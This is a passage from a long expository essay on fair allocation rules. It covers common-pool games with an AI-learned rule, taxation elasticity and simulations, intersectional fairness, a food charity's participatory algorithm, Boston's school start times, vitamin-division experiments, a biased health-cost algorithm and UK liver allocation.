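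Looking further ahead can change this. Suppose everyone normally returns five-sevenths of their offer under equal division and the pool is below its cap. One extra returned coin then makes the pool 1.4 coins larger in every later round, which lets each player keep an extra 0.1 coins per round. The player who returned it recovers the coin after ten rounds, but only if the other three keep returning five-sevenths of their offers.

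Koster and colleagues tested these rules, and a fourth that they developed with AI, on 160 groups recruited online. Forty groups played under each rule for up to 40 rounds, and players did not know how long the game would last.

| Rule | Games with at least one player active at the end | Games with all four active at the end | Inequality in coins kept (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
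| Mixed | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | None | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned with AI | 65% | 36% or 55% | Just over 0.2 |

With four players, the Gini coefficient ranges from 0, when everyone has kept the same amount, to 0.75, when one person has kept everything. The equal and mixed rules had low figures, but most of those groups soon emptied the pool and everyone ended up with little. The choice between the mixed and proportional rules depends on what the allocator wants to preserve. The proportional rule kept the pool going in twice as many games as the mixed rule, but never for all four players.

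### How players fell out of the game

The proportional rule creates a poverty trap, in which having little prevents someone from doing what would bring them more. Below the cap, a player's next offer is 1.4 times what they return. Someone who starts with 50 coins and always returns half of each offer gets 35 coins in the next round and 24.5 in the one after, and their offer falls below one coin after about 11 rounds. Players could return only whole coins, so anyone offered less than one could return nothing and was permanently out. Anyone who returned nothing from a larger offer dropped out immediately.

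A player who noticed in time could escape by returning everything, which would bring someone down to 10 coins back above 50 after five rounds. This costs some bonus money in the game, but poor people outside the game usually have to spend most of what they get on food and rent. Koster and colleagues give the example of unemployment benefits. Cutting them may encourage some people to look for work, but it can also contribute to long-term illness that makes work harder to find.

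In some proportional games, three players dropped out early and the fourth maintained the pool alone. That player no longer faced a conflict between private and common interests, since the whole pool was theirs. The same could happen in a real programme that rewards contribution. Total output might look healthy even after most of the people the programme was meant to serve had left, so an evaluator would need to track how many people remain as well as the output.

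### A rule that let people back in

As in the investment game, the researchers trained the fourth rule on simulated players, which imitated people from 537 earlier games. This time they trained it to maximize the total coins players kept, not votes. With real people, the learned rule produced a total about 150% higher than the proportional rule, with less inequality.

The number of games in which all four players lasted is less clear. The article reports that 65% of games under the learned rule reached the end, and that all four players were active in 55% "of these". That would be about 36% of all games, only slightly more than under the mixed rule. But 65% of 40 games is 26, and 55% of 26 is not a whole number. Since 55% of 40 is 22, the researchers may have meant 55% of all games, which would be a much larger improvement.

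The learned rule usually stopped making offers to players who returned too little, but only for one to five rounds. It then made them a fairly generous offer, which let them start contributing again. It was stricter when the pool was low and divided coins more equally as the pool filled.

This rule follows the principle of maximisation because the researchers trained it only to increase the total. In the example with twenty hours of help, maximisation gave every hour to the most productive player. In the pool game, the same principle led to more equal results than rewarding people in proportion to their contributions. Among the games that lasted to the end, groups with higher totals also had more equal earnings under the learned rule, but less equal earnings under the proportional one. A principle's effect on equality in a single division may therefore be a poor guide to its effect when people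 can respond.

Koster and colleagues also designed a simpler rule that works similarly. It uses the formula above with w set to (R/200)²². When the pool is full, everyone gets an equal share. With 180 coins in the pool, the rule divides only about 10% of them equally, and with 150 it is almost purely proportional. The exponent has to be this high because equal shares of a small pool would leave returning players with too little to take part properly.

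In a second experiment, the simpler rule produced about the same total as the learned one and more equal earnings. In a third, a retrained version of the learned rule produced a higher total, but players preferred the simpler rule and judged it fairer. However, they had read how the simpler rule worked, while the instructions for the learned rule described only its aim. This difference may account for some of the preference, and an agency might also struggle to gain support for a rule it cannot explain.

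The final experiment tested whether more experience would change the results. Groups played three games in a row, each lasting at least 25 rounds. The total rose from the first game to the third under the retrained rule and fell under the proportional rule, even though its instructions explained that the pool would last if everyone kept 29% of each offer. A study that ended after one game would have underestimated the difference between the two rules.

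These players were strangers online who could not talk to or punish one another. People who share a real forest or fishery often develop their own ways of enforcing cooperation, so equal division might work better among them than it did among these players.

### Working under a guaranteed floor

The student income experiments give reasons to doubt that redistribution generally destroys the incentive to contribute, even though the equal-division games might suggest it does. In *Choosing Justice in Experimental Democracies with Production*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1990) reported what happened when students had to earn the income that a rule would redistribute. Their later book gives the detailed results.

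The students corrected spelling mistakes for pay. After each of three rounds, the experimenters taxed those who had earned more than a guaranteed floor and used the money to top up those who had earned less. In 18 groups, the students had chosen their own principle, usually a floor, while in another ten the experimenters imposed a floor without discussion.

| Students | Average corrections in first round | Average corrections in last round |
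|---|---|---|
| Recipients in groups that chose their rule | 3.66 | 5.42 |
| Recipients in groups with an imposed rule | 3.20 | 3.05 |
| Taxpayers in groups that chose their rule | 7.51 | 8.32 |
| Taxpayers in groups with an imposed rule | 7.52 | 8.17 |

Only the increase among recipients who had chosen their rule was statistically clear. That increase is surprising because when a student below the floor earned slightly more, their top-up fell by the same amount, so they gained nothing. If money were their only motive, recipients should have worked less as they came to understand the system.

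Support for the floor was also stable. Of 105 students who ranked the principles, 68 put a floor at the top before starting work and 66 did so at the end. Taxpayers were no less satisfied with the rule than recipients were.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that choosing a rule and then living under it made recipients work harder. They consider group discussion alone a less likely explanation because groups that chose their rule and groups that did not had similar output in the first round. But the researchers classified students as taxpayers or recipients by their results over all three rounds, so the categories partly reflect the output being compared. Only 21 recipients were in groups with an imposed rule. The experiment also had no groups without redistribution, so it cannot show whether having a floor raised or lowered output.

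The imposed groups are probably the better guide to a national programme, because most taxpayers have almost no say in the rule, unlike a student who helps choose one in a group of five. Output in the imposed groups did not fall significantly, which is some evidence against a rapid collapse. Across the experiments, however, students who disagreed with their group's rule made slightly fewer corrections by the end (from 5.24 to 5.03), while those who agreed made more (from 5.42 to 6.92). Many people will disagree with any rule for a whole country.

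These results are compatible with the collapse of the pool under equal division, because a floor lets high earners keep much of what they produce, while equal division gave players only 0.35 coins for each coin they returned. Students in a laboratory also have little to do except the task, so working less benefits them less than it would benefit someone who could go home or take another job.

### How strongly income responds to tax

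Economists measure responses of this kind with the elasticity of taxable income. Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2009), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*, define it as the percentage by which reported income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1%. In symbols,

e = ((1 − τ)/z) × dz/d(1 − τ)

where τ is the tax rate on an extra pound of income and z is reported income. The elasticity covers every way in which people respond, including working hours, effort, choice of career and tax avoidance.

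A higher tax rate takes more from each pound but leaves fewer pounds to tax. With a single rate for everyone, revenue is highest when the rate is 1/(1 + e), where e is the elasticity of taxable income with respect to the share people keep after tax. If the worst-off people earn nothing and the government divides the revenue equally among everyone, this rate also gives the worst-off the most. Worst-off-first then requires a rate of 83% if the elasticity is 0.2, 67% if it is 0.5 and 50% if it is 1. Even someone certain that the principle is right would need to know the elasticity to work out which rate it requires.

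The elasticity also depends on how long researchers wait before measuring it. *Micro versus Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* (Kleven, Kreiner and colleagues, 2025) uses Danish records to estimate a long-run elasticity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 in the short run. The paper's explanation is that extra effort often raises pay only with a promotion or a new job. An earlier draft, *Micro vs Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* (Kleven, Kreiner and colleagues, 2023), examines a reform that cut the tax rate on higher earnings by about 10 percentage points. People who changed jobs had an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.5, while those who stayed showed no response.

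The following table shows the revenue per person at the two tax rates that worst-off-first would require under the Danish estimates, assuming that each person would earn £100 without tax and that everyone has the same elasticity.

| When the government measures revenue | Revenue at a 67% rate | Revenue at an 83% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after the change (elasticity 0.2) | £54 | £58 |
| After people have fully responded (elasticity 0.5) | £38 | £34 |

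The higher rate would do better in a short trial, but it would eventually leave the worst-off with about 12% less than the lower rate would. The real numbers would differ, because the Danish estimates mainly concern higher earners and the example applies them to everyone. The long-run estimate also assumes that people who changed jobs soon after the reform responded much as others eventually would. The draft reports similar responses among people who changed jobs because of mass layoffs, which supports this assumption because they were less likely to have chosen to move.

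### Simulated taxpayers

Simulations can run for much longer than laboratory sessions. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates an economy in which four or ten AI agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. An AI planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets and divides the revenue equally. The agents and the planner learn together over simulations that each last ten tax years.

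The agents could not hide their income, but the most skilled ones learned to reduce their taxes by earning more in some years and less in others, which put more of their income in low-rate brackets. A planner who looked at only one year could not have seen that they were shifting income between years. The agents did not do this under a schedule based on the US federal income tax, whose rates rise steadily with income.

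The agents also affected one another through trade. When the tax rate on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, which reduced the income of the poorest agents even though they were not in the taxed bracket. The standard formula for optimal taxes assumes that one person's response does not affect anyone else's income, which helps explain why the standard way of estimating elasticity failed. Zheng and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 0.87 from the agents' incomes and tax rates, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3.

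According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the planner's taxes matched the theoretical optimum almost exactly in a simple economy with one decision per agent. In the four-agent trading economy, they outperformed the standard formula by 8% on one measure of welfare and 12% on another. The best schedule there taxed middle incomes at the highest rates.

Tacchetti and colleagues report that the original AI Economist study recommended tax rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. There is reason to doubt these rates because the simulated agents had only a few ways to earn money and no families or careers to consider. The size of the rates is a weaker reason for doubt, since an unpopular rate can still be right and the simple formula above also gives rates above 50% for any elasticity below 1. Zheng and colleagues say that their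 results are not ready for use in real policy.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated taxation with up to 100 workers, using a language model to simulate the workers. It varied the length of the tax year, which is the number of steps workers had to adapt before the planner could change the tax again. The planner reached 62% of the best possible welfare with 8 steps per tax year and 90% with 128, with no further gain at 256. The simulations with the shortest tax years also had far fewer steps in total, which may explain part of the difference. But workers' gains from adjusting faded only after about 120 steps, so a planner who judged a tax after 8 steps did so when workers had barely begun to adapt.

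### What a longer game would need

The tree game could include many of these responses with a few changes. Players would harvest over many rounds, and the assistant's available time would depend on how much they had harvested before. They would carry their gains and losses forward, so a bad round could leave them with less seed or poorer tools. They would also need an alternative, such as a paid task outside the fields, because otherwise they would have little reason to work less. If players could also store trees, trade them or leave the game, they could respond in ways like those seen in the tax simulations.

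Under these conditions, the experimenter should compare worst-off-first with a floor, letting some groups choose their rule and assigning one to the others. The game should continue until contributions have stopped changing and players who fall behind have had time to recover or drop out. Players should not know which round is the last, because if they knew the pool was about to disappear, they would have no reason to maintain it.

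How long a study should run depends on the target system. A few weeks might be enough for a shared AI assistant if people can quickly see how their own effort affects the help they get. A study of a tax or benefit rule needs years, because people may respond only when they next change jobs. An experimenter can put a delayed promotion into a game, but needs records like the Danish ones to decide how long the delay should be and how much the promotion should pay.

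## Who the stakeholders are when groups differ and overlap

A game in which each player has only one position would be simpler than most real systems, even if it ran for years. In the tree game, only the density of a player's field mattered. Premise 6 is that the allocator knows who the claimants are and that they fall into clear groups, as the players in the tree game do.

Real systems differ from small allocation games because most people belong to several groups at once, and organisations often speak for their members. Some of the people a rule affects have no part in making it. The parties may also have different roles, as the donors, drivers and recipients of a food charity do, so they may want different things from the rule, not just larger shares of the same thing.

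### Two ways of grouping the same people

Suppose a population has equal numbers of northern women, southern women, northern men and southern men. Each combination is a cell. Northern women have 2 units each, southern women 10, northern men 9 and southern men 5. The allocator can give 4 more units to each person in one cell.

| Who gets the 4 units | Average for women, men | Average for north, south | Worst-off cell has |
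|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6, 7 | 5.5, 7.5 | 2 |
| Southern women | 8, 7 | 5.5, 9.5 | 2 |
| Northern men | 6, 9 | 7.5, 7.5 | 2 |
| Northern women | 8, 7 | 7.5, 7.5 | 5 |

Women have less than men on average, so an agency told to help the worse-off sex could give the units to southern women. Women's average would rise above men's, but the gap between the regions would double from 2 to 4. An agency told to help the worse-off region could instead give the units to northern men, which would close the regional gap but triple the gap between the sexes. Both agencies would have followed their instructions, and northern women would still have 2 units each. The instruction to "help the worst-off group" is therefore ambiguous until someone chooses how to group people.

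An agency that reports only women's average has no reason to prefer helping northern women, even though that looks like the obvious answer here. The average rises to 8 either way, and southern women may be easier to reach. People within a real cell also differ in their situations. If half of the northern women had 0 units and the other half had 4, the agency would face the same problem inside that cell.

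The averages are misleading because women in the south have 8 units more than other women, but men in the south have 4 units less than other men. If the regional difference were the same for both sexes, the averages would be enough to work out all four cells. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) sets out more general conditions under which results for single characteristics are enough to judge their combinations, but an agency would have to check whether its own population meets them.

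### Rules that look fair for every listed group

A rule can treat every listed group equally and still exclude everyone in some combination of those groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. A rule that accepts all the black men and white women, and nobody else, accepts half of all men, half of all women and half of each race, but no black women or white men.

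This result can arise without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar gaps after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that even methods designed for fairness often equalise results for each characteristic separately but leave substantial gaps for combinations of characteristics.

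A priority rule can also create a gap between groups that are not defined by the rule. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) used shelter data from a large North American city to model a rule that housed families before single adults. With enough housing for 5% of people, about 5.5% of refugees would get a home, compared with 4.4% of other people, because refugees were more often in families. This would make refugees' chances 26% higher. Reserving 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults would reduce this relative gap to 13%. The gap is not necessarily unfair, since families may need housing more. But an official may think a difference of one percentage point is trivial, while people competing for a home may care more about their chances relative to others'.

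Each combination of characteristics is a cell, and the number of cells an allocator would have to check grows very quickly. With d yes-or-no characteristics there are 2ᵈ cells, which is 4 for two characteristics, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a more realistic count for Europe. Even without age, three yes-or-no characteristics, three categories of gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities make 2,592 cells, which is more than the number of participants in all five versions of the tree game combined.

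*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out that there is no obvious place to stop dividing people into smaller groups. Dividing without limit makes no sense because, as Kearns and colleagues note, any imperfect rule is unfair to the group made up of everyone it got wrong.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes a method guaranteed to find the most unfairly treated subgroup in a dataset, so that developers can improve the system for that subgroup first. The paper presents this as an application of Rawls's theory. But the method can search only the characteristics that someone decided to record, and it cannot make up for having too few people in a subgroup.

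To deal with small groups, Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this weakens protection for minorities. If the largest acceptable result is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population could get the wrong decision every time and still pass. The measure can also discourage an agency from collecting more data on a small group. A gap of 70 percentage points counts as 0.007 for a group that makes up 1% of the data, but as 0.14 if the agency collects enough records to raise that share to 20%.

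Himmelreich and colleagues suggest setting a minimum standard for every group, much like the guaranteed floor that the students preferred. Suppose the standard is 70% correct decisions, and a check of 20 people from a small group finds 60%. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%. The rule passes if critics have to prove that it falls short, and fails if the agency has to prove that it is good enough. With 1,000 people, the range would be about 57% to 63%, and the rule would fail either way. Deciding who bears the burden of proof is as much a moral choice as a statistical one, and it determines the verdict for the smallest groups.

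### Stakeholders who wrote the rule

After the groups are chosen, someone must still decide who should speak for them and how much each should count. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, had to answer both questions when it wanted an algorithm to help distribute surplus food. Its volunteers drive food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. As Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) explain in *WeBuildAI*, sending food to the nearest organisation saves the volunteers time but tends to favour wealthier areas, where many donors are. The charity's dispatchers had often chosen recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

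Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donors. All had chosen to take part, and all but one were white. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, recent donations and other factors. A computer turned the answers into a formula for scoring recipients. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and then chose whichever version represented them better, and ten chose the computer's.

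For each new donation, every participant's formula ranks all eligible organisations. The algorithm combines the rankings with the Borda rule. If there are m organisations, the one in position k on a list gets m − k points, and the organisation with the most points overall comes first. Almost all participants thought votes should depend on people's roles. Lee and colleagues averaged the participants' suggestions, which gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

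An invented example shows how much these weights can matter. Suppose staff and volunteers rank three organisations from nearest to farthest, while recipient organisations and donors rank them in the opposite order because the farthest is in the poorest area.

| Organisation | Points with votes weighted by role | Points with one vote per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 130 | 18 |
| Middle | 100 | 23 |
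| Farthest and poorest | 70 | 28 |

Under the charity's weights, each staff member had about five times as many votes as each person from a recipient organisation. In the investment game, the poorer players could protect themselves by outnumbering the rich one, but at the charity a group's size had no effect on its total vote. The participants gave staff more weight because they thought staff understood the whole operation best, and even the donors gave their own group little weight.

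Lee and colleagues then applied the new rule to 1,760 past donations and compared the results with what the dispatchers had done.

| Outcome | Dispatchers | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality in donations between organisations (Gini coefficient) | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
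| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random would have spread donations even more equally, with a Gini coefficient of 0.32, but would not have favoured poorer areas. The participants' rule did better than the dispatchers on both need and distance, so poor decisions had caused part of the apparent conflict between these goals. But this simulation used old records, so it cannot show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips, or how a dispatcher, who would still make the final choice, would have used the algorithm's suggestions.

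All participants said that involving several groups made the algorithm seem fairer or more trustworthy, although one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. These opinions come from people who had a say in the algorithm, and the people who ate the food were not among them. The researchers had interviewed some of them for an earlier study, but left them out of this one because they usually knew nothing about how the food reached them and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff from the recipient organisations represented them instead.

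Representatives can be wrong about the people they speak for. The charity's staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips, but the volunteers' own formulas varied widely, and some gave the recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. Nobody could check the recipient organisations' assumptions in the same way, because the people those organisations represented had no formulas. Lee and colleagues planned to include these people in a later version.

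### Boston's school start times

Families in Boston strongly opposed a plan that made one measure more equal between racial groups. For 2018, the school district wanted high schools to start later in the day, because teenagers who start early get too little sleep. To keep bus costs down, it planned to start many elementary schools earlier, some at 7:15. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supplied the scheduling algorithm. According to WBUR (2017), 105 of the city's 125 schools would get new start times.

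The superintendent defended the plan as fairer to racial minorities. GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) reports district figures showing that 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8 a.m. under the old schedule, compared with 31% of black pupils and 27% of Latino pupils. Under the new one, just under half of each group would. By that measure alone, the plan looks like levelling down, because it would have made early starts equally common by making them more common in every group. But teenagers would have gained sleep, and fewer young children would have gone home after dark.

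Many objections concerned differences that the racial figures did not show. The Dorchester Reporter (2017) quotes a single mother whose five-year-old's school would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30 and finish at 1:15, so she would have to pay for care until 6. At the Henderson Inclusion School, where about 42% of the 852 pupils had special needs, the start would move from 8:30 to 7:15. Officials thought this would help those pupils because the earlier buses were more reliable, but many of the school's parents strongly disagreed. Some opponents also disputed the claim about race. According to Metro's *Boston Public Schools Will Not Implement New School Start Times*, the local branch of the civil rights organisation NAACP and other groups said the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour.

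The district withdrew the plan on 22 December 2017, about two weeks after the School Committee had unanimously approved it. In a letter quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017), the superintendent wrote that the plan had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

It is less clear what most families wanted. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito describes having second thoughts after co-writing a newspaper article against the plan. The algorithm's designers had shown Ito a photograph of the protesters, who were nearly all white, although white families made up only about 15% of the school population. Families who were happy with their new times probably paid less attention. Ito concluded that the plan would have been better for most people. That conclusion relies heavily on the designers' account,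 and the NAACP's opposition is a reason not to treat the protest as a defence of white families' privileges. An allocator cannot infer how many people a plan would help or harm from a crowded meeting or from the silence of a majority. The groups also overlapped over time, since elementary pupils who lost sleep under the plan would have gained it back at high school.

People also disagree about why the plan failed. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) attributes the failure to stakeholders feeling excluded. Ito says that the researchers and the district surveyed and met with parents, but that parents could not see which goals the algorithm was balancing or what trade-offs each involved. Both accounts fit one mother's complaint to the School Committee that it had asked parents what they wanted and then done what it wanted.

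Two of the Boston designers later helped San Francisco change its start times. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes how they built a faster tool that let officials explore many acceptable schedules instead of receiving a single best one. The city changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year on transport. UVA Darden's *Optimization for School Schedules* reports a later survey suggesting that most elementary school parents and staff approved. A new state law required later starts, and San Francisco's schools were already reopening after the pandemic, so the comparison with Boston can't isolate the tool's effect. The tool also helped officials, not families, explore the options.

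### Ignoring groups

An allocator could try to avoid these problems by ignoring groups and looking only at each person's situation. In the example with four cells, it would help whoever had 2 units. This works well when the allocator can measure need directly and give the good to one person at a time. For instance, a university that assigns course places by students' rankings does not have to decide whether northern students or female students are worse off.

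Often, though, the allocator has to estimate need. Proxy-means tests like those in Colombia and Indonesia give the same score to all households with the same answers, so they create groups even if nobody names them. Suppose the formula treats a solid house as a sign of wealth, so it misses many poor widows who inherited one. Each decision would look reasonable on its own, and the agency would discover the error only by comparing widows with other people.

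Treating similar people similarly also requires deciding which differences count. Two mothers may have the same income, but one may have a disabled child. An allocator that ignores this difference is still making a choice about grouping, because it puts both mothers in the same group. Kearns and colleagues make the related point that fairness to individuals seems to require stronger assumptions than fairness to groups.

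Some goods can only be allocated to groups. A carload of food goes to one pantry, and the people who use that pantry share the food. A school normally has a single start time, so the Henderson could not open at 7:15 for the pupils who would benefit from a more reliable bus and at 8:30 for everyone else.

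## Disagreement over how to measure benefit

An allocator that looks only at individuals still has to measure how well off each one is. In the tree game and the investment game, the worst-off player was the one with the lowest score, so premise 7, that benefit has one agreed measure, held by design.

### Vitamins and tastes

An older experiment tested whether people divide goods the same way when the same score measures something else. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked applicants to the Hebrew University, most of them aged 18 to 23, how Jones and Smith should divide 12 grapefruits and 12 avocados. Both want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 from each grapefruit and each avocado. They cannot trade afterwards.

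Avocados are useless to Jones, so Smith should have all 12. If Jones has x grapefruits, Jones gets 100x milligrams and Smith gets 50(12 − x) + 50 × 12, or 1,200 − 50x. These are equal when 150x = 1,200, so x = 8. Jones then has 8 grapefruits, Smith has 4 grapefruits and 12 avocados, and each gets 800 milligrams. Splitting each kind of fruit equally would give them only 600 each. Giving Jones every grapefruit would produce the largest total, 1,800, but leave Smith with 600.

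Of 163 people, 82% chose the division that gives 800 each, and only 2% chose the one with the largest total. Yaari and Bar-Hillel then gave another group the same numbers, but presented them as tastes. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either, and both are in the same tax bracket. Only 28% of this group chose the equal division, which gives Jones 8 grapefruits, while 35% chose the one with the largest total, which gives Jones all 12.

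The answers moved further apart when Smith got less out of each fruit.

| Smith's benefit from each fruit | Grapefruits for Jones if both benefit equally | Chose equal benefit: needs, tastes | Chose the largest total: needs, tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 82%, 28% | 2%, 35% |
| 20 | 4 | 82%, 6% | 3%, 47% |
| 9.1 | 2 | 38%, not asked | 12%, not asked |

Most people gave Smith extra fruit to make up for a poor metabolism, but few did so to make up for a weak liking for fruit. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992) describes the same pattern and adds that real problems are not labelled as needs or tastes. One example, from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is a sculptor whose work requires very expensive materials. An arts council could treat the materials as a need, a taste or an investment in productivity, and each choice would suggest a different grant.

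The last row also shows a limit to worst-off-first when everyone agrees on the measure. In this version, equal benefit would leave each person with about 200 milligrams, but most of the 52 respondents preferred to give Jones more.

Two problems about needs can produce different answers even when the possible benefits are the same. In another version, Smith needs a vitamin found only in avocados. Jones needs a different vitamin, and also needs some of Smith's to make use of it. The allocator can again give both 800 units of benefit, or give Jones 1,200 and Smith 600. This time 37% chose 800 each and 38% chose the unequal result. One possible reason is that the unequal result splits the avocados, the only fruit both people can use, six each. If so, people were judging how the fruit was divided as well as how much each person benefited.

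Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked hypothetical questions with a five-minute limit, and they had no evidence that people would make the same choices in real life. But their results are a reason not to assume that worst-off-first would get the same support for other goods as it did in the tree game. That game paid only a small cash bonus, which is not really a need. Support might be higher for food or medical care, and lower for places on popular university courses.

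### Comparing one person's benefit with another's

Besides choosing what matters, the allocator has to compare benefits between people. This looks simple when benefit is measured in milligrams of a vitamin, but not when it is measured in dollars, as in the tastes version. A poor person may offer less than a rich one for a fruit both would enjoy equally, which is presumably why Yaari and Bar-Hillel put Jones and Smith in the same tax bracket.

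Knowing everything about Jones's preferences would not solve this. If Jones likes two grapefruits twice as much as one, the numbers 100 and 200 describe this as well as 1 and 2 do. Suppose we multiply all of Jones's numbers by k and leave Smith's alone. Jones's preferences stay the same, but equal benefit now requires

100kx = 1,200 − 50x, so x = 24/(2k + 1)

Jones should have 8 grapefruits if k is 1, about 5 if k is 2, and all 12 if k is one half. Maximisation is even more sensitive to k near one half, giving Jones every grapefruit if k is slightly higher and none if it is slightly lower. Somebody has to choose k, because neither person's preferences can determine it.

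Worst-off-first requires the allocator to compare only how well off people are, not how much each would gain. This is a practical reason to prefer it for anyone who thinks it is easier to tell who is poor than who would enjoy a gift more.

A common way to avoid choosing k is to score each person's share as a fraction of what they would get if they had everything. When Smith gets 20 milligrams from each fruit, this method gives Jones 8 of the 12 grapefruits and Smith 16 of the 24 fruits, so each has two-thirds of their maximum. Because the method treats Smith's poor metabolism as a different unit of measurement, Jones gets 800 milligrams and Smith only 320. In the needs version, 7% of people chose this division, compared with 82% who gave both the same amount of the vitamin.

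People are willing to make comparisons even when those comparisons may be meaningless. In one version, nobody knew how much vitamin the fruit contained. Jones believed that only grapefruits had any, while Smith believed that both fruits did. 51% of respondents chose the division in which each man would believe he was getting 800 milligrams. More than half of a group of 44 economists and graduate students chose it too, after having several weeks to think about it. Wide agreement on a comparison is therefore weak evidence that the comparison makes sense.

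### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

An allocator that has decided what matters and how to compare it still needs something it can measure. Many American health systems give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex health problems, and use commercial algorithms to identify these patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm, using the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

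The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But care for black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty reaching a doctor, mistrust and discrimination, which can leave a sick patient with little care and therefore a low risk score.

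The health systems wanted to help the patients who would benefit most. They assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and the developers then used cost as a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested only the use of cost as a proxy, by training three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm ranked highest.

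| What the algorithm predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three identified patients who were both ill and expensive, so a developer could have defended any of them, but the proportion of black patients was nearly twice as high under one as under another. The researchers also simulated replacing healthier white patients above the original algorithm's threshold with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably raise it less, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned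 out to have, which a real algorithm would have to predict.

Doctors could overrule the algorithm, but this raised the share of Black patients in the programme only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Working with the researchers, it tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. This was a relatively easy case, because everyone could agree that the programme was for people who were ill. Even so, a count of chronic conditions gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure. Choosing a better proxy for health need means deciding which illnesses matter most. The proxy also has to be hard to manipulate, unlike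 the Colombian poverty score.

### How many years of survival to count

For donated livers in the UK, the disagreement is about more than the proxy. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group sought a system to minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival from the time a patient joined the list. It recommended ranking patients by benefit, defined as how long they would live with a particular liver minus how long they would live without a transplant. A national scheme based on this idea began in 2018.

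*Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the score counts only the first five years. To see why this matters, suppose two patients would both die within five years without a transplant.

| | Patient aged 65 | Patient aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 1 year | 2.5 years |
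| Expected survival with one, counting only five years | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Expected survival with one, counting the whole of life | 12 years | 30 years |
| Benefit over five years | 3.5 years | 2 years |
| Benefit over the whole of life | 11 years | 27.5 years |

The five-year score puts the older patient first, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. Someone who can expect to live 2.5 years without a transplant cannot score more than 2.5, however long they would live with one.

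Two people who agree on worst-off-first and on the medical facts could also choose different patients, because they may define "worst-off" differently. One might give the liver to the 65-year-old, who has the least time left, and the other to the 30-year-old, who will have had the shortest life.

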